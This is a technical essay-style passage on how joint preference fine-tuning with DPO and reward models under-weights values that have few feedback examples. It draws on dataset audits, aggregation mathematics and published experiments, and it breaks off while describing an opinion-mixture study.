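# Why joint preference fine-tuning neglects values with sparse feedback

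## How one policy is trained on feedback about several values

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers ask people, or other models acting as judges, which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They then use these judgments to train the model to produce the better kind of response more often. The judgments usually concern several values, or value dimensions, which are criteria for comparing responses, such as helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or privacy. In joint preference fine-tuning, which is standard practice, developers pool the judgments about all the values and train a single model on them.

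Pooled feedback seldom covers every value equally, and the finished model may follow a value with few examples less than its developers intended. Some researchers attribute this to the loss minimised over the pool, others to the step-by-step process of minimising it, and others to the shortage of examples itself. Still others doubt that unequal data does much harm.

In the hypothetical example used throughout, a developer has 10,000 judged pairs of responses, 9,500 about helpfulness and 500 about privacy. In a typical helpfulness pair, a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. One response finds the mistake, and the other gives general tips. In a typical privacy pair, a user asks for a former colleague's home address. One response pieces the address together from public information, while the other declines and suggests writing to the colleague through their employer. The annotator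 marks the refusal as better.

### Preference pairs and the reward-model route

Each of these records is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$. The older way of training on such pairs, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, summarise, has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. They link scores to judgments through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

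$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

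In the second step the developers train the language model itself, which in this setting bears the name policy and the symbol $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning raises the average score of the responses that the policy generates, minus a penalty for leaving a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

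KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, and could lose general abilities.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from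 another for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of giving response $y$ to the reference model's. The loss falls when training raises the log-ratio of the better response by more than that of the worse one. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

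A larger $\beta$ lets the policy fit a pair while staying nearer to the reference. Suppose training has moved the better response's log-ratio 10 units above that of the worse one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ equals 1 and the loss is 0.31, so the loss still pushes the policy to change substantially on this pair. With $\beta = 0.5$, that quantity equals 5 and the loss is below 0.01. Work on several values has used both settings. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used 0.1, while *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) used 0.5 because lower values made training unstable. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses a variant of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response.

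A pair's influence changes during training. Its contribution to the update is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$. This factor starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair. It shrinks towards zero once the policy orders the pair correctly by a wide margin, and grows towards $\beta$ where the policy has the order wrong.

The formula represents each pair only as two texts and their order, without reference to any value, so the policy can learn any feature that separates better responses from worse ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* therefore sets the condition that no irrelevant feature, such as length or formatting, should predict the label. The privacy pairs in the running example could easily violate this condition. If most of the better responses are short refusals, the policy may learn brevity, or refusal in general, from the 500 pairs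 as readily as it learns discretion about personal data.

### Two ways of pooling

An annotator can combine several values into one overall judgment per pair, which depends on an unstated ranking of those values. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes an annotator who reads the request, matches it to broad and perhaps conflicting principles, decides which takes priority, and only then chooses a response. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. Annotators who rank accuracy, referral to experts and calming anxiety in different orders will prefer different answers, but each records only which answer they preferred.

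Adding up ratings can cause the same collapse. For one of their baselines, Vári-Kakas and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt, each rated from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They summed the four ratings and preferred the response with the higher total. A response rated 5, 5, 3, 3 then loses to one rated 4, 4, 4, 5, by 16 points to 17, and the resulting pair doesn't record that the losing response was rated higher on helpfulness and instruction following. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* that when criteria order the responses differently, no single score can reproduce all the orderings.

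Alternatively, developers gather a separate dataset for each value and merge the datasets afterwards. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has one subset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes a procedure in which developers define the criteria, split the collected pairs into one disjoint subset per criterion, have annotators label each subset by its criterion alone, and combine the results. The total work does not grow, and each judgment becomes easier, though it still requires interpretation. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic let its crowdworkers largely follow their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

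For merged datasets $\mathcal{D}_1,\dots,\mathcal{D}_k$, one per value, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, write the usual training problem as a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_i} \mathcal{L}(\theta;x,y_w,y_l)$$

When every $\alpha_i$ equals 1, this is ordinary DPO on the pooled datasets, up to a constant factor, and a larger dataset contributes more terms to the sum.

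Multi-task learning means training one model on several tasks at once. The tasks share parameters, so an update for one can help or harm another. Training on pooled values is multi-task learning because each value has its own preference pairs and its own loss, and all the losses depend on the same $\theta$. Methods and findings from multi-task learning therefore recur in the debate about neglected values.

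Merged datasets come with a count of pairs for each value, but with overall judgments someone has to reconstruct which values were at stake. Liu and colleagues did this for existing public datasets, using a language model as judge. For each pair and each value, they obtained the probability that a judge committed to that value would choose response A, response B or neither, and they counted the pair as relevant to the value if the probabilities for A and B differed by at least 0.5. A pair can be relevant to several values, so the number of privacy pairs in a pool of overall judgments depends partly on the threshold and on how the researcher assigns pairs that are also relevant to other values.

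### How feedback on a value becomes sparse

Feedback on a value is sparse when the pool holds few pairs in which that value determines which response is better. The simplest cause is that nobody collected more. For example, privacy prompts may need specialist annotators or careful handling of personal data, so the developer may stop at 500 of them. Public data does not always fill the gap. Liu and colleagues had to drop 17 of their 66 values because public datasets held too few suitable pairs.

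A value can also be sparse in a very large dataset because the two responses in a pair rarely differ on it. When Vári-Kakas and colleagues built one dataset per criterion from UltraFeedback, they kept a pair for a criterion only if the two ratings on it differed. An annotator could rate 10,000 pairs for privacy and still produce only 500 usable ones, since most prompts involve no personal data and most paired responses to the other prompts handle it similarly. When Vári-Kakas and colleagues evaluated their trained models, close to half of the honesty comparisons ended in ties, which they attributed to the many creative prompts that contain no factual claim to check.

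Even when a value favors one response in a pair, the pair may carry little separate information about that value. If the more private response is also the more helpful one, a policy can fit the pair by learning helpfulness alone. A pair on which the two values conflict would show how to rank them. Buyl and colleagues sort pairs into those on which the principles agree, those on which at least two conflict, and those on which all are indifferent. In the two safety datasets that they audited with 21 principles, conflicts made up only 15 to 20 percent of pairs.

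Finally, a value may be relevant to many comparisons but matter to few annotators. Annotators give different weight to factual accuracy, conciseness, empathy or tone, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes, and a choice between two responses does not show these differences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found diverging preferences in 24 percent of examples in HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each pair, although this figure does not show how many of those disagreements were about values.

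The way a developer combines annotators' judgments determines what happens to the minority's. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. It draws one of the four at random for training, to imitate ordinary data collection, and takes its test labels from a majority vote. If one annotator in four puts privacy first across 1,000 pairs in which privacy and helpfulness conflict, a majority vote removes that annotator's view. A random draw yields about 250 pairs that favour privacy and 750 that favour helpfulness. This is worse for privacy than having 500 privacy pairs that nothing else in the pool contradicts, and counting privacy pairs would not reveal the contradiction.

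### Values and groups of annotators

The last case involves a different imbalance, between groups of people. Buyl and colleagues distinguish *what* developers align a model to from *who* they align it to. A pool with 9,500 pairs from annotators in one country and 500 from another, all about helpfulness, would be lopsided between groups and contain no feedback about privacy. A perfectly representative panel could still produce the running example if the developer gave it 9,500 helpfulness prompts and 500 privacy prompts.

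The literature often moves from under-represented groups of annotators to under-represented values. Vári-Kakas and colleagues, for instance, begin with an annotator pool in which a majority cares most about helpfulness and a minority about harmlessness, and propose one dataset per value as the remedy. This is reasonable when the groups differ precisely in the values they apply. But groups that disagree usually give opposite labels to the same pairs, so no policy can satisfy both, whereas helpfulness and privacy pairs mostly concern different prompts, so one policy may be able to fit them all. Evidence about under-represented groups therefore applies to under-represented values only by analogy.

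### Share, count and neglect

In the running example, privacy has a share of 5 percent and a count of 500 pairs. The share and the count can change independently. Ten times as much data of both kinds would raise the count to 5,000 and leave the share at 5 percent. Discarding 9,000 helpfulness pairs would raise the share to 50 percent, with the count still at 500. The share also determines how often privacy pairs appear during training. With batches of 16 pairs, the size Liu and colleagues used, one pass through the pool takes 625 updates, and about 44 percent of the batches will contain no privacy pair.

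Neglect means that the trained policy follows a value less than the developers' intended weighting implies, so identifying neglect requires knowing that weighting. If the developers want the policy to set privacy aside whenever protecting it would greatly burden the user, a policy that often does so is doing what they asked. Many papers state no intended weighting, or use equal weights as a neutral default, as Vári-Kakas and colleagues do for their four criteria.

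A more concrete baseline is a specialist model, which is a copy of the same starting model trained only on the pairs for one value. Corrado and colleagues train one specialist per dataset and compute the excess loss, which is the jointly trained model's loss on a value minus the specialist's loss on the same pairs. The privacy specialist would train on the same 500 privacy pairs as the joint model, but those pairs would make up all of its training data. A large excess loss therefore points to an effect of pooling the datasets, because the number of privacy pairs alone cannot explain it.

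Even a specialist adheres imperfectly to its target value. Liu and colleagues trained specialists for 49 values on 4,000 pairs each, and others on synthetic demonstrations. Depending on the base model and training method, the specialists closed on average between 26 and 42 percent of the gap between the starting model's adherence to the target value and full adherence. A joint model could therefore match a specialist and still fall well short of what its developers wanted.

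## How unevenly preference datasets cover different values

The 95-to-5 split in the running example is hypothetical, but some public datasets are more lopsided. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of three datasets concerns each of seven groups of values. The rarest group, justice and rights, made up 1.76 percent of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 0.17 percent of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04 percent of WebGPT Comparisons. Audits from 2025 and 2026 cover newer datasets but sort them by other categories, so there are no comparable figures over time.

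### The Value Imprint audit

To get a list of values, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and kept 120 articles that bear on AI. They labeled each article with the main value it discusses and merged related values into seven groups. These are information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice with human and animal rights. "Information seeking" covers requests with an immediate use, such as where to get a flu vaccination, while "wisdom and knowledge" covers questions asked for understanding.

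Five researchers then read 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF and gave each a single label. On a trial batch of 200 texts that all five labelled, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers used the labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, which then labelled all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons contains answers to questions written with the help of a web browser, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers checked 500 of the classifier's labels by hand and found that 84 percent were correct.

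| Group of values | HH-RLHF, hand-labelled sample | HH-RLHF, better responses | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 66.56% | 78.17% |
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 26.45% | 5.67% |
| Justice and rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

As counts, WebGPT's 0.04 percent share is about 8 of 19,578 texts, and HH-RLHF's 1.76 percent share is almost 3,000 of 169,352 pairs. The HH-RLHF count is six times the privacy count in the running example, although its share is only about a third as large.

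These estimates are rough for rare values. Justice and rights make up 3.12 percent of HH-RLHF in the hand-labelled sample but 1.76 percent according to the classifier. In a random sample of 6,501 texts, chance would explain a gap of about half a percentage point at most, so the true share could be nearly twice the classifier's figure. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.88 for justice and rights but only 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. Obi and colleagues attribute the two low scores to a shortage of examples, but justice and rights had the fewest examples, 203 compared with almost 400 for each of the other two. Texts about justice and rights may be easier to recognise because they cover distinctive topics such as slavery and cruelty to animals.

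A more serious limit is that each label describes what a conversation is about, not whether the value made one response better than the other. The better and worse responses in HH-RLHF have almost identical profiles, with justice and rights at 1.76 percent in both, as one would expect if the labels mostly follow the user's prompt, which the two responses share. In one text labeled justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant asks whether the user is sure. The label doesn't indicate whether the competing response respected human rights more or less. The audit covered only one of the two answers to each WebGPT question and a single answer per Alpaca GPT-4 instruction, so the figures for those two datasets don't describe comparisons.

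Some preference pairs are counted under a value even though they train the model against it. Obi and colleagues found several cases in the civility and tolerance category where the response marked as better was offensive. In one, the user asks how to make society less beneficial to women and the assistant goes along with the request.

### Audits of newer datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers of frontier models keep their preference pairs secret, so audits can only describe public data. The paper examines five open DPO datasets and uses a language model to sort the prompts into twelve task types. Information seeking was the largest type in all four general datasets, making up 51 percent of HelpSteer, 49 percent of UltraFeedback, 38 percent of TuluDPO and 37 percent of ORPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning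 each made up between 2 and 6 percent.

These figures can't be compared with those of Obi and colleagues, even where the names match. "Information seeking" in the newer audit includes requests for explanations, many of which Obi and colleagues would have classified under wisdom and knowledge. The newer audit's twelve task types also leave out values such as honesty and privacy. Value Imprint lists privacy under duty and accountability in its taxonomy, but puts respect for privacy under justice and rights when it describes its findings. Neither audit therefore shows how many privacy pairs these datasets contain. Liu and colleagues came closer to a count per value, and found enough public pairs for only 49 of their 66 values.

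Another approach is to look for whatever predicts annotators' choices, without fixing a list of values beforehand. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express, neither of which an audit of topics captures. A dataset can measure a preference for privacy only if the paired responses differ in how they treat personal data, and its annotators express that preference only if the difference affects their choices.

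*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal across six datasets. One such concept is a response in several paragraphs with headers. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) likewise found that a fairly small set of preferences captures much of the variation between people. If so few features predict most choices, a value outside them decides few pairs, even if its topic comes up often.

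To measure which way annotators decided, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which response better followed each of their 21 principles, then compared its judgments with the human labels. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, when principles conflicted, annotators sided most readily with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Protecting free speech was among the principles they most readily set aside. So even if free speech came up in many pairs, annotators could still decide against it in most of them, and a policy trained on those pairs would learn to rank it low.

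When the applicable principles all favoured one response, annotators still preferred the other in 28.9 percent of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4 percent of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, the second dataset in the audit. Some of these cases must be GPT-4o's mistakes, since principles such as rejecting cruelty also need interpretation. Djuhera and colleagues found a similar mismatch using a reward model as the judge, which agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs in the four general datasets. If the labels in the running example were as unreliable as those in HH-RLHF, about 145 of the 500 privacy pairs would favour the less private response.

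### How processing makes a value sparser

Developers process judgments before they train on them, and a processing step can remove far more of one value than of another.

When developers drop tied pairs, as Vári-Kakas and colleagues did, they lose more pairs if the rating scale is coarser. Suppose one response earns 4 out of 5 for privacy and the other earns 5. The pair is usable on the five-point scale, but if the developer reduces the ratings to "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the responses tie and the pair is dropped. Developers lose the most pairs for values on which responses differ only slightly. Forcing annotators to choose avoids ties, but it also hides indifference, which Buyl and colleagues note that human preference datasets seldom let annotators record. An annotator who sees no difference in privacy has to decide on other grounds, and the choice gives feedback about those grounds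 instead of privacy.

*Votes.* Suppose that 1,000 pairs set privacy against helpfulness and that each annotator, independently, puts privacy first with probability 0.3. A single annotator per pair would produce about 300 labels in favour of privacy. A majority vote among three produces fewer, because at least two of the three must agree:

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

A majority vote among three annotators leaves 216 labels for privacy, and a vote among five leaves 163. Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree leaves 27 labels for privacy and 343 for helpfulness, so privacy's share of the labels drops from 30 percent to about 7. Voting raises the share of any value that most annotators put first.

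Djuhera and colleagues built the UltraMix dataset by keeping only pairs with good prompts, useful task types and a preference order that a reward model confirmed. It is 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and gives better results on key benchmarks. A quality filter like this could remove privacy pairs at a high rate, because a reward model that favours detailed answers may score a refusal to find someone's address below a response that gives it. They did not measure this, and their benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, would hardly show the loss.

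An overall judgment does not record which criterion decided it, but PKU-SafeRLHF allows a partial check because its annotators labelled helpfulness and safety separately as well as giving an overall preference. For each kind of label, Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how strongly the labels favoured them in conflicts. The overall-preference ranking put 25.6 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1 percent in the opposite order from the safety ranking. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so this is only weak evidence that helpfulness counted for more than safety.

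### Keeping disagreement instead of voting it away

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the treatment of disagreement affects the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five criteria, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who differed in 85.3 percent of cases, counting even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8 percent as toxic.

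Ali and colleagues used the toxicity ratings to build five training sets, each with a different rule for handling disagreement. They then trained seven models on each set with DPO and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from before this training.

| Rule for combining ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
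| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring unanimity did. Ali and colleagues conclude that voting discards the information in raters' disagreements.

The training sets differ in size, which complicates this conclusion. Keeping every rating yields 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three times as many as one rating per response. Requiring unanimity leaves only around 260 responses, if the 85.3 percent figure holds for toxicity, so its poor result may reflect the small dataset more than the loss of dissenting views. Averaging is the more informative comparison. It also reduces each response to one rating and hides the disagreement, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating.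 Majority voting may have done little better than taking one person's rating partly because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers. Ratings of 2, 4 and 5, for example, average to about 4 but have no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random.

Coarser ratings also led to smaller reductions in toxicity. With every rating kept, toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale, and 0.198 with a two-point scale without neutral ratings.

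In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are much more suspicious of raw ratings. They argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, especially on questions about values, and that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. In their analysis of two datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, so the choice of filter can change which value a label supports. The same split vote can come from a rater who consistently puts privacy first or from one who answers haphazardly, and a developer needs repeated or overlapping questions to tell a minority value from noise.

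### From coverage to neglect

None of the audits shows that models trained on these datasets neglect rare values. Obi and colleagues did not train a language model on the data they labelled, and they accept that uneven numbers do not necessarily make a model perform badly. They are concerned about variety, because a few texts about rights cannot represent the range of situations in which rights matter. Adding near-copies would increase the share of such texts without covering more situations.

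In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, the dataset with a larger share of mathematics did not always produce better mathematics scores. Mathematics makes up 29 percent of ORPO and 17 percent of TuluDPO. Both models in their main comparison scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on TuluDPO, while training on ORPO gave better scores on the school-level problems of GSM8K. They suggest that the number and quality of examples may matter more than the share. The two datasets differ in too many ways to settle that, and skill at mathematics is an imperfect proxy for adherence to a value.

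Joint training can weaken the gain on one value even when the data is balanced. Ali and colleagues collected the same number of ratings for toxicity as for emotional awareness and trained models on each criterion alone and on both together. Training on toxicity alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243, while joint training lowered it by only 0.159. Emotional awareness rose by practically the same amount either way, 0.083 alone and 0.084 jointly.

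## The view that the pooled loss turns example counts into value weights

A pooled loss is an average over preference pairs, so a value with more pairs has more influence on it. A developer who collects 9,500 helpfulness pairs and 500 privacy pairs therefore gives helpfulness 19 times the weight of privacy, even if no one chose that ratio. The simplest account of neglect attributes it to this weighting alone, but whether the weights change the trained policy depends on how much the two values compete.

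### From pairs to weights

Let $n_i$ be the number of pairs for value $i$, $N$ the size of the pool, $\ell_j$ the loss on pair $j$, and $L_i$ the average loss over the pairs for value $i$. Grouping the terms of the pooled average by value gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\theta)\;=\;\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,L_i(\theta)$$

Each value's average loss is weighted by its share of the pool. In the running example, the pooled loss is $0.95\,L_{\text{help}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{priv}}$.

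The weights determine how large a rise in privacy loss a given helpfulness gain can offset. A change that lowers the average helpfulness loss by 0.01 lowers the pooled loss even if it raises the average privacy loss by 0.18, which is about a quarter of the 0.69 at which every pair starts. A developer who considers the two values equally important would accept a rise of no more than 0.01. The size of the rise that can be offset depends on privacy's share of the pairs, not on the number of privacy pairs.

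### When one policy can satisfy both values

Suppose that some setting of the parameters, $\theta^*$, minimises the helpfulness loss and the privacy loss at once. No other setting does better on either, so none does better on any positively weighted sum of the two:

$$\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta^*) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and all } w_i > 0$$

When one policy can do best on both values, it is optimal whether the examples are split 95 to 5, 50 to 50 or 5 to 95. Much of the running example may be like this, since a policy can find the mistake in the spreadsheet formula and also decline to find the colleague's address. Reweighting the values would not change which policy is optimal either.

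Mistaken labels do not change this conclusion. If 145 of the 500 privacy pairs favour the less private response, and the policy cannot tell those pairs from the others, its best prediction is a 71 percent chance that the more private response is preferred. That figure comes from the split among the privacy labels, so it is the same whether the pool contains 500 helpfulness pairs or 9,500.

Training may still end before the policy has learned both values equally well. When all the labels are consistent, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite setting, because a wider margin always lowers it. Privacy's share of the examples can therefore affect how well the policy has learned privacy when training stops, but this effect comes from the optimisation process, not from where the loss has its minimum.

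### When the values give opposite labels to the same comparison

Now suppose that annotators compare the same two answers to the address request. Response A gives the address and response B declines. A fraction $q$ of the labels apply helpfulness and favour A, while the rest apply privacy and favour B. With $m = \beta\,[h(A) - h(B)]$, the average DPO loss on this comparison is

$$-\,q \log \sigma(m) \;-\; (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

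Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$, or $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Writing out the log-ratios and dividing by $\beta$ gives the odds of the optimal policy:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy's odds are the reference model's odds times the label odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows the multiplier for three splits.

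| Split of labels | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 95 to 5 | 19 | 361 | about 6 × 10¹² |

At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier equals the odds of the labels. Developers commonly use a smaller $\beta$, which exaggerates the majority's share. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the labels split 60 to 40, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 98 percent of the time.

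The reward-model approach, in which the fitted scores differ by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, has the same optimum. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a small difference in reward can then shift a large amount of probability, so slight errors in combining labels can greatly change the policy.

Training stops well short of the largest multipliers. A factor of 6 × 10¹² requires the two log-ratios to move 29 units apart, and the updates shrink as the gap grows. On a 95 to 5 comparison, the net update is proportional to $q - \sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.45 at the start to 0.07 when $m$ reaches 2. Stopping early does little to protect privacy, because if the reference model is indifferent, a factor of 1,000 is enough to cut the private answer's probability to 0.1 percent. The formula is also less reliable for responses that the reference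 model gives hardly any probability, because DPO's implied reward is poorly calibrated there, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out.

The $q$ in the formula is the split of labels on one comparison, which can differ greatly from the split across the pool. If the developer has each of the 500 privacy pairs labelled once for privacy and once for helpfulness, and the labels always conflict, the split is 50 to 50 and the multiplier is 1, no matter how many spreadsheet pairs the pool contains. The 95 to 5 row applies only if helpfulness labels outnumber privacy labels by 19 to 1 on the address requests themselves. Audits of topics or criteria across a whole dataset do not measure the split on individual comparisons.

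Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute the exaggeration of majority preferences to the penalty for leaving the reference model. They show that it persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 preference leads the optimal policy to give the majority's response every time. They argue that stopping training early does not correct this, because the training target is itself biased. They propose a different penalty, based on the entropy of the policy, under which the optimal policy reproduces the reward model's preference probabilities. With this penalty, their measure of the mismatch between policy and reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

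Matching the labels makes sense when people differ over a question with several legitimate answers, but less sense when values conflict. With a 95 to 5 split, a policy that matched the labels would reveal the address to 19 of every 20 people who asked. Developers who want privacy to take priority in such requests need a rule for resolving the conflict, which reproducing the label counts can't provide.

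### When the values share limited parameters

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, because the policy may not fully separate the situations in which each value applies.

A model with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose helpfulness pairs always favour the more detailed response and privacy pairs the less detailed one. The first parameter, $a$, is a general preference for detail. The second, $b$, is a preference for discretion that applies only when a request involves personal data. The margins are then $a$ for helpfulness pairs and $b - a$ for privacy pairs. The model's ability to recognise personal data sets an upper limit on $b$. The table gives the probability that the best-fitting model assigns to the response marked as better.

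| Limit on $b$ | Helpfulness at 95:5 | Privacy at 95:5 | Either value at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 56% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 97% | 99.3% |

With a limit of 0, the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of request, and the result is the same as with opposite labels on one comparison. With a limit of 10, the unequal shares lower privacy by about 2 percentage points. With a limit of 4, they lower it by 32 points, even though no two labels in the data contradict each other. The share therefore matters most when a model can only partly tell the situations apart.

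A reward model with shared parameters can contradict even unanimous labels. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. The fitted reward can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers it, because a single set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons and other comparisons dominate the fit. A response that every annotator prefers on privacy grounds could lose in this way. The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show how common they are, and it assumes fixed features, whereas real reward models usually learn theirs.

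This kind of failure can occur even when counts are equal. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a linear reward can contradict the majority's preference on a pair even when every pair is compared equally often. Ali and colleagues also found that toxicity fell less after joint training, although both criteria had the same number of ratings, so the result is hard to attribute to each criterion's share of the data.

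Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that a preference's influence scales with its frequency in the dataset. They simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model agreed with one group's judgments 56.2 percent of the time and with the other two groups' 41.2 and 40.3 percent. Using separate models for clusters of similar raters increased overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but each group had 20 raters who judged about the same number of prompts, so frequency can hardly explain the gap. The simulation is better evidence that one simple model cannot fit three conflicting preferences.

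### An experiment with eleven mixtures of opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used opinion data to test the effect of example shares directly, varying the shares and holding everything else fixed. The study drew on OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. It kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

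They rewrote half of these questions in 25 ways each for training and set the other half aside. For each comparison, they then built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The prompts and the number of examples stayed the same. In the DPO data, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the share determined how often each group's answer was labeled the better one, so the same comparison could get opposite labels. They set $\beta$ to 0.1.

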